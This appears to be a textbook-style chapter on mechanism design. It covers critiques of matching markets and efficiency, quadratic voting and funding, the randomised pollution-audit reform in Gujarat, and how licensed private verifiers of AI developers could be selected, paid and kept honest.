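Crowding out makes a mechanism fail at its own goal, but other critics object to mechanisms that work as their designers intended. Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, uses Boston's school match to argue that a design can enact a theory of justice while it looks like a technical repair. Philosophers distinguish *ideal theory*, which asks what justice requires in a society where everyone complies with it, from *non-ideal theory*, which starts from existing injustice. Hitzig holds that mechanism design can put an ideal theory into practice in a city that is far from ideal. The design's objectives then drift from the policymakers' goals, and the people affected find it harder to challenge the policy on moral grounds. Weyl (2019), in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*,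 argues that matching theory has also shut down debates about desegregation, busing and taxes.

Deferred acceptance takes each school's priority order as given. Gita got the place at Oak because Oak ranked her above Iris, and whether Oak should have ranked her higher is a moral question that the algorithm does not settle.

Smaller details can matter just as much. Boston used to reserve half the seats at each school for pupils who lived within walking distance. Suppose a school has four seats, two of them reserved, and six applicants in lottery order: Ann (near), Ben (far), Cal (near), Dee (far), Eve (near) and Finn (near). If the school fills the reserved seats first, Ann and Cal take them, and Ben and Dee get the open ones. The same four pupils would have got in without any reserve. If the school fills the open seats first, Ann and Ben take them, and Cal and Eve get the reserved ones. The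 order of filling, which looks like a programmer's choice, therefore decides whether Dee or Eve gets in.

Boston filled the reserved seats first, which cancelled most of the advantage that the reserve seemed to give local children. Umut Dur, Scott Kominers, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez describe how discovering this led the city to abolish the reserve.

The episode supports Hitzig's charge, since the detail had gone unnoticed for years, but it also provides the best reply to it. Because Boston had a written rule, economists could find the problem and the city could then decide the question openly. New York's schools also made moral choices when they hid seats to fill with pupils they preferred, but they had no written formula that anyone could inspect.

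### Experts who design alone

Every model leaves things out, and Weyl argues that mechanism designers, who come from a narrow social group, cannot tell which omissions matter. The people affected often can, but the mechanism accepts only a bid, a ranking or a vote from them, while experts communicate with each other through seminars and papers. If outsiders may judge only the final results, the harm has to happen before anyone corrects the design. Weyl is also a mechanism designer and includes *Radical Markets*, a book written with Eric Posner, among the works at fault.

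Weyl wants designers to give up some *optimality*, meaning performance within the model, for *fidelity* to the world and *legibility* to the public. Legibility matters because people can criticise or adapt a rule only if they understand it. Weyl doubts that anyone can define legibility formally, because a test of whether a mechanism is "obvious", such as Li's, would count chess as obvious and an ordinary conversation as extremely complicated.

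*Why I Am Not A Technocrat* also raises the worry that applied mechanism design has done more harm than good. The matches and auctions have a better record than that. After New York's reform, for example, officials had to place far fewer pupils themselves. Weyl has a stronger case that spectrum auctions reward those who can coordinate to game them. Bidders signalled through their bids, and owners could gain by withholding television stations.

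*Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that nobody defends "technocracy" under that name, and that only opponents call supporters of evidence-based policy "technocrats". Legibility can also mislead. Boston's old school assignment rule was easy to understand, yet families who ranked schools honestly lost out under it. Deferred acceptance is harder to explain but much easier to use. Weyl accepts that legibility conflicts with other aims, so the disagreement is partly about how much performance a designer should sacrifice for legibility.

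### Efficiency against independence

Ngo (2026), in *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, objects to efficiency as economists' usual goal. Ngo defines autonomy roughly as the ability of a person or group to survive and pursue its plans even when others are hostile. Economists tend to ask what happens at the margin, but political power depends on what happens in the worst case, so a change can make everyday dealings more efficient and still leave people easier to coerce.

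One of Ngo's examples is the prediction market, where people bet on future events and the odds reflect what they know. Suppose a group wants a government to adopt some policy. It could subsidise a market on the date the government will announce the policy, with all bets void if it never does. An official could bet on a date, make the announcement that day, and collect the subsidy, which would then be a bribe even if the official had never spoken to the group.

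A tax on land value is another example. Economists like it because nobody can respond by producing less land. In effect it charges owners for keeping others out, much as a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment does. But a community centre would owe as much as a shop on the same plot, so its members could no longer live cheaply outside the market. Becoming more self-sufficient can reduce a group's income tax but not its land tax.

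Readers of the essay challenged both examples. One thought that an official who profits from knowing a date usually does no harm, and worried more about people who bet against a project and then sabotage it. Another noted that supporters of land taxes have long proposed sharing the revenue equally, which would let anyone afford a plot of average value. Several said that economists already study trust, national identity and commitment. Ngo concedes that there is no formal theory of autonomy yet.

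Designers can choose a goal other than efficiency, and the participation constraint already gives people some protection by letting them refuse. Ngo's objection therefore applies most strongly to schemes that compel people to take part, like the footbridge tax that left Emil and Faye worse off. But a right to refuse protects people less if staying out becomes harder once everyone else has joined.

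### Quadratic voting and funding

Two of these critics have designed mechanisms of their own. Weyl is a leading advocate of *quadratic voting*, and in 2018 Vitalik Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed a related scheme, *quadratic funding*.

In quadratic voting, a person may cast several votes on one question, but *n* votes cost *n*² credits, so the first vote costs 1, the second another 3, and the third another 5. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close a street to cars. Closure is worth $10 to each of three residents and would cost a shopkeeper $50. An ordinary vote closes the street by three to one, for a net loss of $20. Now suppose the credits are dollars and everyone thinks each extra vote raises their chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Each vote is then worth $2 to a resident, who buys one, and $10 to the shopkeeper, who buys five for $25. The street stays open by five votes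 to three.

Honesty is not a dominant strategy here. The number of votes worth buying depends on how likely a vote is to matter, and people who misjudge this will buy too many or too few. If votes cost real money, the rich also have more say. Organisers usually give everyone the same budget of tokens instead. How voters spend their tokens shows how much they care about one question compared with the others on the ballot, but not whether they care more than other voters do.

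Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried the token version in 2019 to rank more than a hundred spending bills. Each legislator had 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill or one vote on each of a hundred bills. A bill on equal pay came first, with 60 votes. The exercise produced a usable ranking, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary vote would have produced a worse one.

Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. If donor *i* gives *c*ᵢ to a project, the project receives

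$$F=\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2$$

and a matching fund pays the difference. Nine people who give $1 each secure $81 for their project, while one person who gives $9 secures only $9. The formula counters free-riding. With nine equal donors, another dollar from one of them brings the project about $9, so each keeps giving until a dollar of project spending is worth only a ninth of a dollar to them personally. At that point it is worth a full dollar to the nine together, which is the efficient place to stop. Somebody still has to supply the other $72.

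Both rules favour many small contributions over one large one, so one person can gain by posing as several. The single donor could split the $9 among nine fake accounts and raise the project's total to $81. In the street vote, one resident could register three fake voters, spend $3 on their votes and win by six to five. Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding for open-source software since 2019, therefore has to screen its donors.

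Real people can achieve a similar effect by cooperating. If two legislators each want six votes for a favourite bill, each spends 36 tokens when acting alone. If they each cast three votes for each bill instead, both bills still get six votes, but each legislator spends only 18 tokens.

### Before a rule takes effect

A designer who plans a fine should first find out why most people already comply. In Asnières, parents were late for only about 0.6% of pickups before the fine, so habit and duty already kept nearly all of them on time. A small flat fine is risky where most people already comply, especially if it looks like the worst that can happen. An AI developer facing a small fixed fine for failing to report a safety incident could likewise conclude that nothing worse will follow. The designer can explain whom the conduct harms, make the penalty grow with the harm, and keep a heavier sanction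 in reserve. A trial should start in a few randomly chosen places, because cancelling the Israeli fine did not undo its effects.

To address Hitzig's objection, the designer should list the settings that determine who wins, including dull ones such as the order in which a school fills its seats. The designer can rerun past cases under each setting, as Roth and Peranson did with old matches of doctors, and publish who would have gained and lost. Elected officials can then see whom each setting favors before they choose between Dee and Eve.

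The French working group is a small example of what Weyl recommends. It first proposed a flat €10 per half-hour, close to the Israeli fine, and switched to income-based charges only after further meetings. But its members were volunteers, and parents who volunteer to discuss lateness may not be the ones who are often late. A designer should also seek out the people the rule would hurt most and check that they can predict how it would affect them.

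To meet Ngo's objection, the designer has to ask what a hostile person with money could do with the rule, and whether people who dislike it could stay out without losing too much. For quadratic voting, that means checking identities before anyone receives tokens. A secret ballot would also help, because neither legislator could then confirm that the other had kept their bargain.

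## Who pays the auditor: the pollution audit experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the official system had factories openly hire and pay their own pollution auditors, whereas a firm in Laffont and Tirole's model of capture has to secretly pay the inspector to stay silent. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat that measured how much this arrangement distorted the auditors' reports and tested whether a different one would work better.

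### The old system

In 1995 farmers sued the state for letting factories dump effluent into an irrigation canal, and the Gujarat High Court responded by ordering plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had too few inspectors to monitor the roughly 20,000 plants it oversaw. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

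The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants reported an average price of 24,000 rupees. Visiting a typical textile plant and taking all the measurements cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken them all. A plant that broke pollution limits needed only plausible numbers, which an auditor could supply most cheaply by making them up. An auditor who reported violations could expect to lose the client. The researchers also found signs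 that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but the average price suggests that few plants wanted to pay for it.

The board assumed the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board never acted on them. The court refused in 2010 and, as Harvard Kennedy School (2016) recounts in a teaching case, ordered the board to put the data to "meaningful use".

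### Four changes to the rules

By then the experiment had begun. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In each region the researchers picked about half the plants at random for a new system, 233 in all, and the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
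2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again. Auditors knew that these *backchecks* would happen but not where. The colleges audited only a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

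An auditor has both kinds of hidden knowledge that trouble a regulator, since only the auditor knows what the instruments showed and whether they were used at all. A backcheck tests for both at once, because invented numbers will rarely match a real second reading.

Backchecks are more likely to catch routine liars than occasional ones. Suppose each plant has a 20% chance of a backcheck. An auditor who invents the readings at one plant has an 80% chance of escaping, but one who does so at ten plants has only an 11% chance of escaping at all of them. In the second year, an auditor with ten plants who fell from the top half to the bottom quarter would have lost 175,000 rupees.

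### How often the auditors lied

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges also check a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not go to the board or affect anyone's pay. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **All pollutants: readings within the legal limit** | | |
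| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| **Particulates in chimney gas: readings just under the limit (75–100% of it)** | | |
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. For particulates, auditors under the old system reported only 7% of plants as over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. They most often reported a number slightly below the limit, which made the plant appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean. This practice became less common under the new system but did not disappear.

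Plants that cleaned up only for the audit are unlikely to explain much of the result. Plants knew the date of an audit in advance but not of a backcheck, so some may have run their filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. That would produce a gap between the two readings even if the auditor was honest. But real emissions vary too much for nearly three-quarters of plants to fall in such a narrow band. A plant facing a stricter auditor would also have had more reason to clean up for the audit, which would have made the new system look worse.

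### The same auditors under both systems

The new system offered good terms, and more auditors volunteered than it needed. If it had attracted the more honest auditors, the results would show only that some auditors are better than others, and a state that extended the system to every plant would see less improvement than the experiment found.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare how the same firms reported under each. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system. Selection of better auditors therefore does not explain the 15-point difference across all firms, since the difference within the same firms was at least as large.

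The comparison also counts against two other explanations. If auditors had improved because they had more money, or because they knew economists were studying them, they should have improved at all their plants. The comparison is less conclusive for the gap between reports and backchecks, for which there were far fewer readings. For that gap, the same-firm estimate is somewhat smaller than the overall one, and an estimate at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if there were no effect.

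### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a new survey measured pollution at 408 of the plants, including some that had never filed a report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a reduction of 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

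The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, even though pollution fell. Biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, shows how this can happen. Among plants that discharged without further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would lower that average by about 61 milligrams per litre, to 130, which is still more than four times the limit.

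The dirtiest fifth or so of plants made almost all the reductions, probably because plants that broke the law by a modest amount had little to fear from an honest audit. When the board's own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases. It did so in over 70% of cases when the reading was more than ten times the limit.

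The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because the plants with those readings had long records of violations and their other samples were also bad. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. These figures depend on rough estimates of pollution's harm and leave out some cleanup costs.

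### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment tested the four changes together because there were too few plants to test each one separately. It therefore cannot show what effect adopting only some of them would have.

The evidence on the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the backchecks is weaker. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before accuracy affected their pay. Their readings then drifted down during the first year, and jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations as soon as the accuracy bonus began. The plants had no reason to become dirtier that month, so auditors had probably still been understating pollution. The threat of a backcheck also seems to have improved accuracy somewhat by itself. Auditors who had recently had a surprise backcheck at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at other plants under that system.

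Higher pay alone was probably not enough to make auditors report honestly. Honest work under the new system cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the old routine, but the average fee rose by only 21,000. Without backchecks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers. With backchecks but no random assignment, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, because plants would have chosen their own auditors. With random assignment at the old prices, the fee would not have covered the cost of honest work.

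Conditions also favoured the package. A second team could measure the same chimney within days, at modest cost, and compare its reading with the auditor's. The board was willing to act on what it learned, and in the year before the study it had cut off the power or water of about 10% of the plants. The study lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors and backcheckers to learn to collude.

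### What Gujarat kept

In 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and backchecks. A court had created the audits, so the changes also needed court approval, which came in 2015. Software now picks the auditor for each plant, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed amount.

The backchecks did not continue, although J-PAL's press release for the new guidelines, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, lists double-checking of auditors' work among the requirements. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which helped to fund the study, officials were still only reading the reports four years later, and nobody was returning to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had adopted the "practicable"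 suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. The approved changes did not include the accuracy bonus.

Gujarat therefore adopted a different system from the one the experiment tested. A plant can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but it can still bribe the one it is assigned, and without backchecks the auditor risks little by accepting. The board and the researchers continued to work together and later tested a market in pollution permits in Surat.

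### Attempts elsewhere

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied Gujarat's model but left their own rules unchanged. Neither had a private audit system to reform, and a new audit requirement would have been open to legal challenge. Under the rules in force in 2019, plants there only had to certify their own compliance once a year.

India's national government has since decided to use private auditors across the country, partly because nearly half the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant. Its rules of August 2025 borrow from Gujarat. They assign projects to auditors at random, as Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains, and they forbid auditors to have other business with the plants they audit. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries may also hire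 their own auditors to check their compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the audit reports.

The National Productivity Council, which belongs to the government department that promotes industry, will certify and monitor the auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*. Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden* reports that plants' operating permits, which used to expire after five to fifteen years, now stay valid until someone finds a reason to cancel them, so more will depend on the auditors than before.

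Italy provides better evidence that random assignment can work outside Gujarat. Mayors there used to appoint the auditors of their own towns' accounts, but in 2011 the country began to assign auditors at random. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) found that towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. The improvement was larger where the risk of capture had been higher and where the auditors had more expertise. The study measures the towns' finances, not the honesty of the audits, but it suggests that changing who picks the auditor can help even without the other changes made in Gujarat.

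### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agency that rates them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that found signs of the same bias. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from pools of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and differences between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

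Neither study assigned agencies at random, so the evidence is weaker than Gujarat's. It is also harder to show that a rating agency lied, because a rating is a forecast that may take years to prove wrong, and a second expert can honestly disagree with it. The same difficulty could arise with private verifiers who judge whether an AI developer's model is safe.

American reforms have mostly let companies keep choosing their own auditors and rating agencies. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 put company auditors under a new oversight board. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to charge for their ratings in advance. An agency that already has its fee loses less by giving a low rating, but it still wants to be hired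 to rate the issuer's next bond.

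## Licensed private verifiers for AI developers

Most plans for private checks on AI would let developers choose their own verifiers, as companies that issue bonds still choose the agencies that rate them. A developer knows how its model behaved in tests, how hard its staff looked for faults and which tests they skipped, while outsiders know only what it publishes. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that nobody outside the industry can tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one, because the companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing.

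### Regulatory markets

In December 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who now works at the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI. In the revised version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that existing approaches have two deficits.

Legislatures can't easily specify in a statute what a safe machine-learning model must do, because nobody writes the model's rules by hand, people use it in ways its developers never tested, and the technology changes while they draft the law. Hadfield and Clark call this the technical deficit. Governments have mostly responded by leaving the details to standard-setting bodies outside government. This creates a democratic deficit, because industry committees don't answer to voters, and deciding how much risk to people's health or livelihoods a society should accept in return for more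 efficient services is a question of values.

Under a *regulatory market*, the work is split as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's software approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
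3. The government obliges companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. It keeps auditing the regulators against the outcome, and makes rules to keep them honest and in competition with each other.

A private regulator could write rules and punish violations, as a public agency does, but Hadfield and Clark mainly hope that competition will lead it to invent better tools. A bank's private regulator, for instance, might require the bank to let software continually sample its transactions and test its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would build such tools. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each.

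The authors say that regulatory markets will not work or be appropriate in all circumstances. A country with unusual requirements might have to pay more for private regulation or do the work itself. The plan also leaves the government with a mechanism design problem, because it must know whether the private regulator is trying, even though it no longer needs to know how to make a model safe.

A government can judge private regulators by outcomes fairly easily when the outcome is fraud, because a bank processes enough transactions for a lax regulator's results to look bad within months. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a developer under a careful regulator has a 1% chance of causing one each year, and a developer under a lax regulator has a 3% chance. If each regulator oversees five developers for ten years, the careful one has a 61% chance of seeing no catastrophes (0.99⁵⁰), but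 the lax one still has a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰). A government that waits for outcomes will learn too little, too late, so it has to judge the regulators' methods instead. That requires some of the technical knowledge it hoped the regulators would provide.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require companies to take part. The government would authorise and oversee several competing private bodies, and a developer could ask one of them to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. People harmed by a user's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer under tort law, which lets victims claim compensation. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law unless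 legislators added those harms to the standard.

Ball proposes certifying companies instead of individual models. Many earlier rules applied to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but missed models that gained much of their reasoning ability from later training. Developers also now change their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date.

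A voluntary scheme has to satisfy the participation constraint, which means a developer will join only if the protection is worth more to it than the extra care costs. Suppose misuse of a developer's model causes $100 million of harm a year, and courts make the developer pay for 40% of it because many claims are hard to prove. A strict verifier demands safety work that costs $30 million and halves the harm, while a lax one demands much less.

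| $ million a year | No certificate | Strict verifier | Lax verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from misuse | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| Developer's compensation to victims | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's safety work | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| **Total cost to developer** | **40** | **30** | **5** |
| **Loss left with victims** | **60** | **50** | **95** |

Without the legal protection, the developer would not do the safety work the strict verifier requires, because it would cost $30 million and save only $20 million in compensation. With the protection, the work is worth its cost to the developer, and the victims are also slightly better off. But the developer would gain far more by choosing the lax verifier, which would leave the victims much worse off than if there were no scheme at all. The plan therefore depends on the government keeping lax verifiers out. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes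 safeguards against it.

### State experiments

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation. It called the private bodies *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which has become the usual term. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, describes what three states have done with the idea.

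California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. Connecticut has gone furthest. Its AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a multi-year pilot due to begin in July 2027. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), whose certificates will help a company defend itself in court but won't shield it completely.

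Connecticut's weaker protection changes the amounts in the table. If a certificate only halved what a developer owed, the strict verifier's client would pay $30 million for safety work and $10 million in compensation, the same total as with no certificate. The lax verifier's client would pay $5 million for safety work and $19 million in compensation, a total of $24 million. Weaker protection leaves victims with some compensation, but it also gives developers less reason to hire the strict verifier. The pilot hasn't started, so there is no evidence yet about which kind of verifier developers will pick.

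### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make private checks compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any training after the original run. The bill would create two kinds of private check, depending on a developer's size over the previous three years.

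| | Compliance audit (section 4) | Independent verification (section 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Question for the checker | Does the developer follow its own published safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices good enough? |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
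| Who selects the checker | The developer | The developer |
| Rules on money | The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Left to later regulations |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The largest developers would need both. An IVO would examine the models a developer uses internally as well as those it releases. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the IVO would have to disclose any limits on what it could examine. The IVO would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a gentler draft before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it was responding, and the IVO would have another 7 days to say whether the response was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent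 catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

Outside that emergency, the IVO can only make recommendations. Section 5 sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or missing a report, but none for rejecting the IVO's advice. Later regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

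The IVO must judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, and mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this standard would allow a model with $200 billion in expected benefits and a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard, but the IVO will have to estimate the benefits and decide how to weigh them against lives unless the regulations do so. Hadfield and Clark wanted to return this kind of choice to elected governments.

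### Who hires and fires the verifier

Section 5 requires a developer to "retain" a licensed IVO, so the developer selects it. The section does not say who pays, although "retain" suggests that the developer does. It also does not say whether a developer may dismiss an IVO after a critical report and hire another. The Commerce Department must find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and must write rules on conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding. The ban on tying fees to results appears only in section 4, and it would not be enough anyway, because a verifier could still lose the client for reporting honestly, as auditors could in Gujarat.

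The AI Frontiers essay's main objection to IVOs is that verifiers have a financial reason to lower their standards when the developers they certify select and pay them. The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead, which puts the insurer's own money at risk. Supporters reply that an IVO must also keep its licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Fathom describes it, verifiers compete and improve their methods, and the government can revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field".

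Fathom itself thinks that how evaluators are appointed matters. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares an earlier draft of the bill with proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI, and calls OpenAI's the weakest at separating developers from testers because developers would hire their own auditor. Fathom prefers evaluators with a government licence and protections for their financial independence. The FRONTIER Act requires a licence but still has the developer hire the evaluator.

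The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO more reason to be honest the more clients it has. An IVO that reports a serious fault loses that client, while one that stays silent loses its licence, and with it all its clients, if the fault later comes to light. For an IVO with ten equally valuable clients, reporting costs a tenth of the business, so reporting is the better financial choice if the fault has more than a 10% chance of coming to light. With two clients, the chance must be above 50%. An IVO with a single client loses all its business if it reports, so staying silent at least gives it some chance of survival.

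Only a few companies are likely to meet the revenue and spending thresholds in section 5. If five IVOs divided six developers, most would have one client each. Competition between verifiers, which Hadfield and Clark count on to improve verification methods, would then weaken the threat that is supposed to keep verifiers honest. A single IVO serving every developer would have the most to lose from a scandal, but the government would find it very hard to shut it down. Fathom treats the choice between one verifier and a competitive market as an open question.

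The market is thin. Many of the organisations that assess AI models are small, as Tech Policy Press notes, and this makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they test. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how many IVOs exist and what threatens their independence. Stopping developers from firing their verifiers would be simpler. An IVO that served a fixed term and could not lose the client over a critical report would risk much less income by being honest, however few clients it had. The government could also assign IVOs at random, as Gujarat now assigns its auditors.

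### Paying auditors who find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a model of an AI race to show why a government that pays auditors for each violation they catch can destroy the market for good auditing.

In the model, companies compete to be the first to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips safety work develops *s* times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the prize is large, the companies as a group do better if they all work safely whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. Left alone, they settle on safe work only when that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping safety work doubles the speed, these thresholds are 50% and 83%. Bova calls the range between them the dilemma zone, where every company takes a risk that all of them would be better off avoiding. The formula leaves out harm to outsiders, which would widen the zone.

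An auditor can catch unsafe companies and slow them down. It first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff, which give it a fair chance of detecting unsafe work. Without them, it detects nothing. Companies see whether the auditor has invested before they decide how carefully to work. In the dilemma zone, the prospect of a good audit can be enough to make a company work safely, which leaves the auditor no unsafe work to detect.

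To see the effect on the auditor's income, suppose good auditing costs 1 per client and the government has 3 to offer as a reward. A client works safely if its auditor is good, and unsafely if its auditor is poor.

| Government's payment rule | Good auditor's profit | Poor auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to every auditor | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 |
| 3 for catching unsafe work | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 3, unless the government finds unsafe work that the auditor missed (which it does half the time) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1.5 |

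A flat payment rewards auditors for saving money on tools. Payment by results, which Bova calls an *Adversarial Incentive*, is worse for a good auditor, because a good auditor deters the unsafe work that would have earned it the reward. Auditors then stop investing in tools, companies notice, and unsafe work returns. The third rule, a *Vigilant Incentive*, pays an auditor for a client with a clean record, provided that the record is accurate.

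In the example, the third rule makes good auditing the better choice only if the government uncovers more than a third of what poor auditors miss. If it uncovers a fifth, a poor auditor earns 2.4 and a good one earns 2. Raising the reward to 6 would lower the threshold to a sixth. Bova says that governments using Vigilant Incentives need a strong capacity of their own to monitor the market.

Strong incentives for auditors also have a drawback if AI turns out to be less dangerous than feared, because good auditors then slow down companies that would have done little harm. The government has to set the payments before it knows how dangerous AI will be. Bova finds that private auditors balance this slowdown against the reduction in risk much better than a government that regulates the companies directly.

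These results come from a simulation of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, which gradually copy the most successful strategies. Reducing the number of auditors to about 10 makes no difference, but reducing the number of companies to 10 weakens the benefit of paying auditors, and the largest developers probably number fewer than 10. The model also matches companies with auditors, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a developer look for a lenient auditor.

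### Losing a licence

The FRONTIER Act creates something close to a Vigilant Incentive, because the profit from holding a licence can motivate IVOs as a reward would, although the Act does not pay them one. Under the bill, the government must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified fail to reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make it. An IVO therefore keeps its income if its clients are safe but loses it if it misses a fault.

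The exception for reported faults is sensible because it lets an IVO protect itself by putting a fault in writing. Otherwise, an IVO that found a fault its client would not fix might do best to hide it. The exception may lead IVOs to list every conceivable weakness, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order too many tests. The bill partly guards against this by requiring the recommended correction to have been adequate, and clients who pay for the reports will not welcome such lists either.

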